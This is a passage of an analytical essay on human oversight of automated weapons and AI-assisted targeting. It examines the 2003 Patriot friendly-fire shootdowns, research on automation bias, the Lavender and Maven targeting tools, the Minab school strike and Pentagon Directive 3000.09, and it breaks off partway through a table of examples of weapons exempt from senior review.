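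The crew could have prevented the shootdown by waiting, because the inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. Headquarters knew more but had no direct link to the battery. The airmen could have followed a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF if they had known that theirs had failed. On the British account, a human did approve this shot, but had almost nothing to check the computer against except the IFF challenge, which had also failed.

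### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before any launch. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In principle, this meant that a person had to approve a launch, where before they could only veto it, but the safeguard failed ten days later.

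Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the official account. One battery reported his jet to battalion headquarters as an Iraqi missile, and headquarters recorded it as one. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected the supposed missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery. Each report made the other units "increasingly confident", and headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles.

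Hawley gives a different account, in which the tactical director at headquarters said, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. They were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation based on unnamed Army sources, also describes an order to ready the launchers followed by an automatic launch. If Hawley is right, nobody decided to shoot. The director consented to the launch without realising it, and nobody could veto it because nobody knew it was coming.

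Accounts differ on what the radars had detected. US Central Command, which ran the war, said that the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track where there was no object, and that the interceptor found White's aircraft nearby when it reached the spot and switched on its own seeker. Riggs's sources say that the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but that the interceptors launched before anyone could look. That check might have exposed a mislabelled jet, but perhaps not a false track. Riggs adds that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so the disagreement may never be settled.

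Both batteries used Patriot radars and software, so a fault that caused an error in one could well cause the same error in the other. The second battery's report was therefore less independent of the first than it seemed. Multi-party approval adds little when all the parties rely on the same kind of faulty evidence.

The crews could also abort the interceptors in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not done so. Hawley considers this hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. Riggs reports that the screens showed a missile destroyed and that the soldiers were euphoric. Nothing on the screens suggested a reason to abort. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted, though NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that Central Command's investigators also found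 violations of standard launch procedures.

### The false alarms that crews caught

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the war and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriots therefore shot down a friendly aircraft on about one flight in 20,000:

2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005%

But measured against the occasions on which they fired, the error rate was very high:

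2 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

Both figures are correct. Friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very small chance of error per flight led to a large share of wrong shots. The Board makes the same point about identification failures. It calls the system's largely automatic operation, which would have suited a heavy missile attack, a poor match for a sky with so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles.

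The shootdowns also include only the errors that nobody caught. Riggs, who travelled with a Patriot battalion, reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. He saw one himself before the invasion, when soldiers were watching an apparent missile and an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The target was a Navy F/A-18. On the night White died, another battery about 100 miles to the south saw the symbol for his companion's aircraft change to a missile symbol. According to Riggs's sources, its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time to examine the data and held fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's jet saw 15 missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but it held fire.

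So, if these accounts are accurate, the operators stopped many more false engagements than they let through, which is the best evidence from the war for keeping a human in the process. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a military spokeswoman who listed nine Iraqi missiles destroyed and six more that Patriots left alone because of where they were going to land. Trusting the symbol was such bad doctrine partly because, with hundreds of false tracks and about 15 real missiles, a missile symbol was more likely to be false than true. However, the crew that shot down White were not simply careless, since Riggs's sources say this track looked highly credible and unlike any false one they had seen before.

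A battery in Jordan had met the same problem before the invasion, but nobody passed the warning to the units in Kuwait.

### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, reacted to the second shootdown by withdrawing all their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and requiring its own approval for each engagement. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can be given, so the decision more or less took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

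The British changes were mostly technical. The commander who reviewed the inquiry asked for an IFF check with a ground or air controller after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning that would work in all types of failure. The Defense Science Board wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, better data links and more operator control over major actions. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed the encrypted IFF mode, which had already performed badly in many exercises.

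The Army added a layer of oversight to firing decisions and began to teach crews how to question the computer's classifications. An internal briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had conceded that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, officers' skills at tracking everything else in the air had "atrophied". But Hawley says that the Army did not lengthen training much and still moved people out of the job before they became good at it.

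In 2006 the Army tested new software together with a new coordination centre, which was meant to take over the decision to fire from the two people in a van. Hawley's team observed the trial and found that friendly-fire shootdowns, and the lost or confused tracks that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent", though Hawley's 2007 report gives no count. The trial showed that updating the software and adding more people to the decision had not solved the problem. Because the test unit had not reached its training targets, the trial can't show how much of the problem was due to the software and how much to the training.

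Hawley is not neutral, because he had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and the Army ignored the warning. But the Board reached similar conclusions about training and operator control. He also says a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry told him the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

### Experiments on automation bias

The two shootdowns cannot show how often people accept a machine's mistake, because there are only two and investigators chose them for their outcome. In experiments, researchers can put the same error in front of many people and compare the results.

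Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported one of the basic experiments in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that alerted them to problems and recommended actions, others without one. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Participants who had it did worse at monitoring than those who didn't. They made what psychologists call errors of omission, missing events that the computer didn't flag, and errors of commission, following its wrong advice when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

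A follow-up, *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), tested whether a second person helps. Two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to make errors of omission and errors of commission. Training people about automation bias reduced only errors of commission. For a Patriot crew, shooting at a false missile would be an error of commission, which suggests that training might help somewhat but that putting a second soldier in front of the same screen might not.

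In an experiment closer to weapons use, published by the engineer M. L. Cummings in 2006, participants supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight with the help of a computer that recommended how to allocate them. Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, reports that operators who only had to approve the computer's choice were significantly less accurate when it was wrong. He does not give the number of participants or the size of the drop, so his summary does not show how much the effect would matter in practice.

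Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports a much larger study, of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing a recommendation, from an AI for some and from a human analyst for others. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people who knew a little tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and participants' self-confidence also affected how much they relied on the AI. The sample makes this good evidence about the general public, but the participants were not trained operators and no lives depended on their answers.

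The evidence that a brief veto is worse than a brief approval is weaker than Sharkey's guidelines suggest. He argues that a short time to veto an attack leaves no room for doubt and strengthens automation bias, and he cites the Patriot shootdowns as his example. This is plausible, since a person in a hurry will check less. But the Tomahawk result he relies on concerns approval, and the British inquiry describes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as deciding to launch, not as failing to interrupt a launch. The F/A-18 case fits his argument only partly, because the tactical director apparently did not know that there was anything to veto.

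### From the laboratory to the control van

A Patriot crew differs from experimental participants in ways that could make automation bias either better or worse.

Training is the obvious difference, but it does not always help. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. In 2003, training had made the problem worse. The Army's own board criticised "rote drills", and crews that had practised a fixed response to a missile symbol were probably less likely to question it than untrained people. Exercises with false alarms might have made crews more willing to question the symbol, and the Defense Science Board recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley says that a badly trained crew makes a system fully automatic in practice,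 whatever mode it is in.

Workload is also hard to reproduce in an experiment, which lasts a few hours at most and has to include enough machine errors to measure something. An air-defence crew may wait for weeks. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Rare errors that come after long boredom should be harder to catch than errors that come every few minutes, so experiments may underestimate the problem. However, the crews in Iraq only partly fit this pattern, because they had seen so many false tracks that some had become suspicious.

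The war itself offers some evidence that time pressure mattered. On the same night, two batteries in the same battalion saw the same kind of false missile symbol. One shot down White and the other held its fire. The main difference Riggs reports is that the battery that held its fire was farther from the front and had time to check. This fits what one would expect, but it is weak evidence because it is a single comparison based on unnamed sources.

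The stakes were also higher for a Patriot crew than for a participant in an experiment, who loses only a point for rejecting a correct recommendation. A crew that rejected a correct missile warning could expect to be hit, and in 2003 the missile might have carried a chemical warhead, since intelligence briefings had predicted chemical attacks near Karbala. Firing in those conditions may be a reasonable response to bad information rather than a bias. It is hard to say how much checking is adequate when the computer shows a missile heading for the crew's own position. A more reliable label or a separate source of evidence would probably help such a crew more than advice to be sceptical.

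### Lives saved, and mistakes without automation

In 2003 Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no Iraqi ballistic missile caused any coalition casualties or damage. A missed missile can easily kill more people than a mistaken shot at an aircraft. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, a timing error had built up because the computer had been running for so long. Technical specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but had not made installing it a priority.

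In a more recent example, Iran attacked Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025. CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) reported no American or Qatari casualties. A Qatari general quoted by Janes said the defenders stopped the first seven missiles and 11 of the next 12. About 44 American soldiers were responsible for defending the whole base, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 256 Today's *Defending Iranian missile attack ‘largest single Patriot engagement in US military history’*. The base was largely empty by then, so the defense may have saved few lives.

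Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks that a saturation attack by ballistic missiles clearly requires a high degree of automation, and that operators who trust the machine too little can also cause disaster by intervening too much. Reserving automatic mode for ballistic missiles and leaving all other decisions to humans does not remove the danger. The batteries involved in the F/A-18 shootdown were under that restriction, but it did not help because the computer had already misclassified White's aircraft, or a false track near it, as a ballistic missile.

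People also make such mistakes when no automatic classification has misled them. On the day of the Tornado shootdown, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on US Marines at Nasiriyah. The US Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) attributes the attack to poor communications and a changed battle plan, and says the pilots acted appropriately given what they knew. Two days later a British tank fired on another outside Basra and killed two soldiers, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. An American pilot also attacked a Patriot battery during the war after mistaking it for an Iraqi missile site.

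The deadliest case came in July 1988, 15 years before the Iraq invasion, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew mistakenly believed that a fighter was descending to attack them. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the ship's own data showed an aircraft climbing steadily on a commercial route. *Machine Failing* argues that the Navy's way of developing software made the crew likely to fail. That is a fair point, but following the computer's altitude data would still have been safer than following the crew's reports.

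Such errors still happen. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook an American F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile in the Red Sea and shot it down. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group's lawyer was the first to notice friendly markers on the supposed missile, and that someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The ship also fired at a second jet but missed, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

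In March 2026, during fighting with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E jets by mistake. All six crew members survived. According to Newsbomb's Greek-language report *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*, the Wall Street Journal attributed the shootdowns to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot who fired three missiles, but Reuters could not verify this. If this account is true, one pilot shot down more friendly aircraft in a single incident than Patriot did in the whole Iraq war. But nobody knows how many aircraft human pilots and gunners correctly leave alone, so these incidents cannot show whether people or automatic systems make fewer mistakes per aircraft they encounter.

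## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

A Patriot crew has only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but an army choosing what to bomb mostly sets its own deadline and could in principle spend a week checking one building. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran both used software to process targets faster than their staffs could by hand. Both say a human approved every strike, and the dispute is over how much thought went into the approval.

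### From raw data to a proposed target

Both countries' tools are decision-support systems. The Israeli military describes its version in an online statement, IDF (2024), which it updated in October 2026. In outline, the process is:

1. Intelligence comes in from satellite and aerial images, intercepted communications, informants, captured documents and public sources.
2. Software combines these data and directs an analyst to a person or building that may be military.
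3. The analyst examines the evidence behind the suggestion and decides whether it meets the legal definition of a target.
4. An authorised intelligence officer approves the analyst's finding.
5. An operational commander weighs the military gain against the expected harm to civilians and decides whether to strike.

This is formally multi-party approval, but the officer and the commander both rely heavily on the analyst. They cannot easily tell if the analyst has accepted the software's suggestion without opening the sources.

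The American process is similar. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg News investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, "targeteers", lawyers, commanders and launch crews as participants. Palantir's Maven Smart System now sits between the incoming intelligence and the later reviews. It merges more than 150 kinds of data into one picture, and staff also use it to plan and coordinate operations.

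### The claims about Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of an Israeli system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who, according to the text republished by Progressive Hub, had served in the Gaza war and used AI to generate targets. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts, and a White House spokesman quoted by Dawn said the United States had not verified them either. The Guardian also reported the story, but its article is not independent confirmation because it spoke to the same officers.

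The officers' main claims and the military's answers are:

| Subject | The officers | The Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many suspicious characteristics they match | Cross-references existing intelligence; does not predict who is a terrorist |
| People marked | Up to 37,000 at one point | Lavender is not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack |
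| Human check | About 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the person was male | An analyst must examine each case independently and an officer must approve it |
| Errors | The army knew that the system was only 90% accurate | The tools reduce errors (it gives no rate) |
| Permitted civilian harm | 15 to 20 civilians for a low-ranking target | Commanders assess each strike individually, never by category |

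One officer quoted by Longreads (2024) gave the figure of 20 seconds and called the human role a "rubber stamp". According to the same text, the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to look at the raw intelligence. Another officer, whom Common Dreams identifies only as B., said checks lasted "just a few seconds". SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes an officer who reported having permission to kill 15 to 20 civilians in an attack on a low-ranking target and said the army did not want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people.

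The officers described two related tools. Habsora, Hebrew for "the gospel", suggests buildings rather than people as targets. According to The Conversation, Where's Daddy? tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they went home, often to their families. The permitted number of civilian deaths is especially important here because an attack on a man is most likely to kill his relatives when he is at home.

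"90% accurate" could mean that nine in ten of the people marked were militants, or that the system correctly classified nine in ten of all the people it assessed. These are very different claims when most of the population are civilians. If the first meaning is right and the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been marked by mistake. Checking that a person was male would catch the women among them and hardly anyone else. The limit of 15 to 20 civilians must have been a ceiling for some strikes, not the typical number killed. Had the army attacked everyone on the list and killed 15 civilians each time, more than half a million people would have died. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a Utrecht University project, put the total killed at that time at more than 33,000.

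### Israel's denial

In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF calls Lavender "simply a database" and denies any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In its longer statement, the IDF adds that the people who identify targets do not decide whether to strike them.

Most of this denial concerns the rules, while the officers were describing what they did. Both accounts could be largely true if analysts were supposed to examine every case but often didn't in the first weeks of the war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts, but this is hard to do on whether Lavender rates people as likely militants, and on whether commanders had a standing allowance of civilian deaths for junior targets or assessed each strike separately. The military's records of how long analysts kept each file open would help show who is right about the checks,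 but its statement doesn't include any.

The two sides agree that the software directed attention to particular people and buildings, but they dispute whether anyone then examined those people and buildings properly. The military says that it first used Habsora in an operation in 2021 and that the software suggests objects for analysts to research. It also says that an analyst can't rely on Lavender alone to identify someone as a target, which implies that analysts do use it as part of the evidence.

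*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while using it. Fortune reports that the data behind Lavender included some civil defence workers, so people with similar habits might have scored too high. An analyst who spent 20 seconds on each name would be unlikely to notice or report such a pattern.

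### Maven and the opening of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Russian site 72news.ru (2026), relaying The Atlantic, puts the total at 13,000 in the first weeks. The monitoring group Airwars, cited in The Intercept (2026), found that far more sites were attacked in the first days than in any recent American or Israeli campaign.

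The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that US forces used Maven, an AI-enabled system, to generate targets and rank them by priority. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

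Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), said that AI helped his staff get through vast amounts of data while humans made the final decisions on what to attack and when. Nothing in the published reporting contradicts his account of who formally made those decisions. But the Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility for the war's most notorious strike or named whoever approved it.

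There is little public evidence about how accurate Maven is. Just Security reports that in early tests it correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those results may be well out of date, and recognising a tank in an image is a different task from noticing that a military compound has become a school.

### The school in Minab

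At about 10:45 on the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day there.

Estimates of the death toll vary. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. In early April the Minab prosecutor gave a final figure of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher. Earlier reports were higher. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites at least 175 and notes that Iran's internet shutdown made checking difficult. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes a journalist who doubted every figure because they all came from the Iranian government, and the US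 government had not confirmed any.

The school had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. An Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that it became a separate, fenced-off site more than a decade ago, though it still lay within the base's outer walls. Commercial satellite images show that the school had its own walls and entrances by 2017. A 2018 image shows a football pitch, play markings and brightly painted walls.

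American targeting records still listed the site as a Guard facility. One US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that the officials who prepared the target relied on seven-year-old satellite pictures in which no school appeared. But pictures that old would date from about 2019, after the playground had appeared, so either they were older than reported or they showed signs of a school that nobody recognised. If nobody recognised the signs, newer pictures might not have been enough to identify the school.

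Reports also differ on whether there was a chance to stop. A photo caption published by Fox News refers to two strikes about 40 minutes apart, which might have left time to cancel the second. But a teacher who survived told Drop Site News about two simultaneous sounds, in an account quoted in Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. A munitions specialist consulted by Reuters judged from images that the school and the base were hit at the same time or almost the same time. Even if there was time to stop, someone would have needed a reason to, and every record in the main database supported the attack.

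### The investigation

Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that within days of the strike, US investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom.

Most public information about the findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg in September. They described a series of small failures rather than a single catastrophic decision. They said the order for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets, the intelligence was out of date, and some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. They also said nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site.

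These teams check that a proposed target is military and help compile "no-strike" lists of places such as schools and religious sites, according to Michigan Public (2026). Hegseth had cut their staff by about 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Their review was not compulsory, but it had become routine. The officials said that planners had also decided not to involve the team, so the staff cuts only partly explain the lack of a review. The officials were unsure whether a review would have caught the error.

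A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, said the school was the intended point of impact, and judged that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Cooper had told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise-missile base. Even if the surrounding compound was such a base, that would not make the school a lawful target.

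The Pentagon has not published its report on the Iran school strike. In July, the Russian state outlet Sputnik, summarising CNN reporting in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), said that the department had for months failed to begin the inquiry's final phase. Officials cited by Bloomberg said in September that the inquiry had been all but complete for several months. In October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, Hegseth's advisers told staff that they would hold the report until after the elections. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. 72news.ru reported that by 22 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not publicly explained the strike.

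### The evidence linking AI to the strike

Limited, second-hand evidence links AI to the mistake at Minab. Officials involved in the investigation say that staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, that it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day, and that excessive reliance on AI contributed to the mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Centcom had declined in March to say whether AI played any part.

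No public evidence shows that AI misidentified the building, chose it independently or launched the attack without human approval. The wrong label was in the database before anyone entered the site into Maven. It is unclear whether "recommended" means that Maven's software ranked the site highly or that staff using Maven did. NDTV reported that over-reliance on AI "was behind" the strike, but the officials listed it as only one of several causes.

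The most specific claim about AI is that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if the software worked as its contract required and its users skipped a check they thought it was doing, which would be a form of automation bias.

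### How many checks fit into an hour

The time available for each target is:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ number of targets

At the 20 seconds per person reported for Lavender, one analyst could approve 180 people an hour, compared with two if a proper check takes 30 minutes. The 30-minute figure is an assumption that allows time to look at a recent image, read the sources behind the classification and search for contrary evidence. A difficult case would take much longer. The table also assumes that reviewers work 12 hours a day and do nothing else.

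| Targets | Time per check | Total hours of work | Days for one reviewer | Days for ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people (Lavender) | 20 seconds, reported | 206 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 37,000 people (Lavender) | 30 minutes, assumed | 18,500 | 1,542 | 154 |
| 1,000 targets (Iran, first day) | 30 minutes, assumed | 500 | 42 | 4.2 |
| 13,000 targets (Iran, first weeks) | 30 minutes, assumed | 6,500 | 542 | 54 |

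The third row shows the effect of the cuts at Centcom. The original civilian-harm team of ten could have checked the first day's list in less than a week, while the one remaining member would have needed six weeks. In a single day, ten people could have spent about seven minutes on each target, and one person about 43 seconds. Seven minutes may be enough to notice a football pitch on a satellite image, but it is probably not enough to find a note in a separate computer system.

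In Gaza, checks longer than 20 seconds were probably possible even with so many names on the list. A hundred analysts could have spent half an hour on every name in about 15 days. The real task would have been harder, because the list kept changing and someone had to confirm where the target was and whether civilians were present shortly before each strike. But the army could have assigned more people or attacked fewer targets to allow longer checks. According to Fortune, the officers said they kept checks short partly because most people on the list were not important enough to justify the time.

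### Would slower humans have made the same mistakes?

The officials' account of Minab gives some support to the view that speed made approval a formality. They said the compressed schedule created urgency that, combined with the other gaps, led to the error. A long chain of reviewers can also make each person less careful, since everyone can assume that someone else has checked the basic facts.

But slower reviewers who read the same database entry would have seen the same wrong label. People made such errors before Maven became central to American operations. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification, which led the Biden administration to expand the civilian-harm teams. Extra time at Minab would have helped only if someone had used it to re-examine the site. An attentive person could spot the change, as the analyst did in 2019, and the civilian-harm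 review was the step most likely to prompt another look. So the old record was probably the main cause of the strike, while the haste and the staff cuts removed the best chances of correcting it. AI's contribution is harder to judge without the Pentagon's report.

The haste was also a matter of policy. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. American troops and bases were within reach of Iranian missiles, and a slow campaign would have given Iran time to fire more of them. That is a serious military reason to strike many targets at once, but it doesn't justify checking them in a hurry beforehand. The United States chose the date of the attack, and the Minab site had been in its records for years. The planners' best defence is that no staff can keep every entry in a huge database current, so the serious checking has to wait until a site reaches the list for attack.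 That makes the last few days before a war the worst time to rush the checks. Hegseth's public attitude can't have encouraged caution. Two days after the strike, he promised a campaign with "No stupid rules of engagement".

In Gaza, the limit on civilian deaths matters more than the speed of approval, if the officers' account is right. A commander who spent a whole day on each junior militant could still approve a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. But software can greatly increase the number of strikes to which such a limit applies. If analysts can find only a few dozen junior militants, the limit applies to a few dozen strikes, but with a list of 37,000 people it could apply to thousands, even if an analyst checks every name carefully. A book on military AI, published under a pseudonym and later attributed to the head of an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a "human bottleneck" in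 finding and approving targets as a problem, but that bottleneck also limited how much harm a bad rule could do.

Automation could also improve the checks. After Minab, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. A computer can compare thousands of old records with new images, which a team of ten could not do in a day. But staff may trust automation to catch every error, as some at Centcom apparently did before the feature existed.

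## The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, contains the Pentagon's best-known rules on machines and the use of force. It governs how the department designs, approves and uses weapons that can choose their own targets. It does not cover Maven, because Maven is not a weapon. In 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that describes a future in which AI acts first, the President ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, and committees in both houses of Congress drafted their own rules.

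Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first version of the rules in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the January 2023 version was the first major update. The new version is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds a flowchart, a set of ethical principles and a working group to help with reviews, but Breaking Defense (2023) found no major new limits in it. The original definition of an autonomous weapon, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to "a human operator". The new one says only "an operator", but the meaning is the same because the new text defines an operator as a person.

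### Judgment and termination

The central rule requires the Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Because the rule concerns what the weapon permits, a design that gives an operator a full minute to examine each target may comply even if the operator approves every target in two seconds. The department tries to address this by requiring the armed services to certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment, and by requiring controls that show clearly which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine.

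The directive does not define "appropriate". This makes some sense, because a single fixed rule would be too strict for a gun that shoots down mortar rounds or too loose for a drone that searches a town for hours. But the lack of a definition also makes it very hard to show that a particular weapon breaks the directive's rule.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, although the department sometimes describes it that way. An official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive sets out how autonomous weapons can be approved, and by definition these need no further input once activated. The official may have been making the much weaker claim that a person always decides to activate the weapon.

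The rules on stopping are more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. This built-in stop works even without a radio link, but it would not necessarily prevent a mistake within those limits, such as a drone attacking an ambulance.

The only weapons for which the directive guarantees that a person can interrupt an engagement are "operator-supervised" ones, which it defines by that ability. For other weapons, it requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Switching a system off in this way may prevent further attacks but not stop one already under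 way.

The directive also accepts that some attacks will hit unintended targets. It requires the department to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It expressly rejects never firing as the standard, although that would be the safest policy.

### Six consents for a type of weapon

Unless an exemption applies, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it is fielded, or made available for operational use.

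| Stage | Officials who must all approve | Some of the things they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The design allows human judgment, keeps to limits of time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets; test plans and a preliminary legal review exist |
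| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Demonstrations show that operators can exercise judgment; tests cover realistic conditions; engineers can correct the software quickly; the legal review is complete |

A weapon needs six approvals from four officials, any of whom can block it. Three of the four are civilians, so the review is also a form of political control. The officials judge whether the weapon is a good idea, unlike the crews who check a nuclear launch order, and they have test results and lawyers to help them.

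These officials approve a type of weapon, not each attack. Suppose they approve a drone that hunts for mobile missile launchers in open desert. Commanders may then send it out a thousand times without asking them again. The officials will not know where it is going each time, who is nearby or how old the intelligence is. Their approval is a form of predelegation, and control over each attack depends on the rules of engagement, the law of war and the commander's orders. Under the directive, people who authorise or operate these weapons must act with "appropriate care", but it does not require a second person to sign off on each attack.

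This division of labour is reasonable, because senior officials could not consider every shot and an operator in the field could not evaluate years of test data. But the review can't catch an error like the one at Minab, where the information about a particular building was wrong.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive encourages software updates so that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly, and it requires more testing after changes. But the review rule is hard to apply to software that engineers update constantly, because the directive does not say how many small changes add up to a substantial difference.

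### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, and the directive does not cover some other systems. The examples below illustrate the directive's text and are not actual department decisions.

| Example | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank formation chosen by an operator | No | Semi-autonomous, because a person selected the specific group |
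| A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a certain model | Yes | A model of tank is a class of targets, not a specific group |
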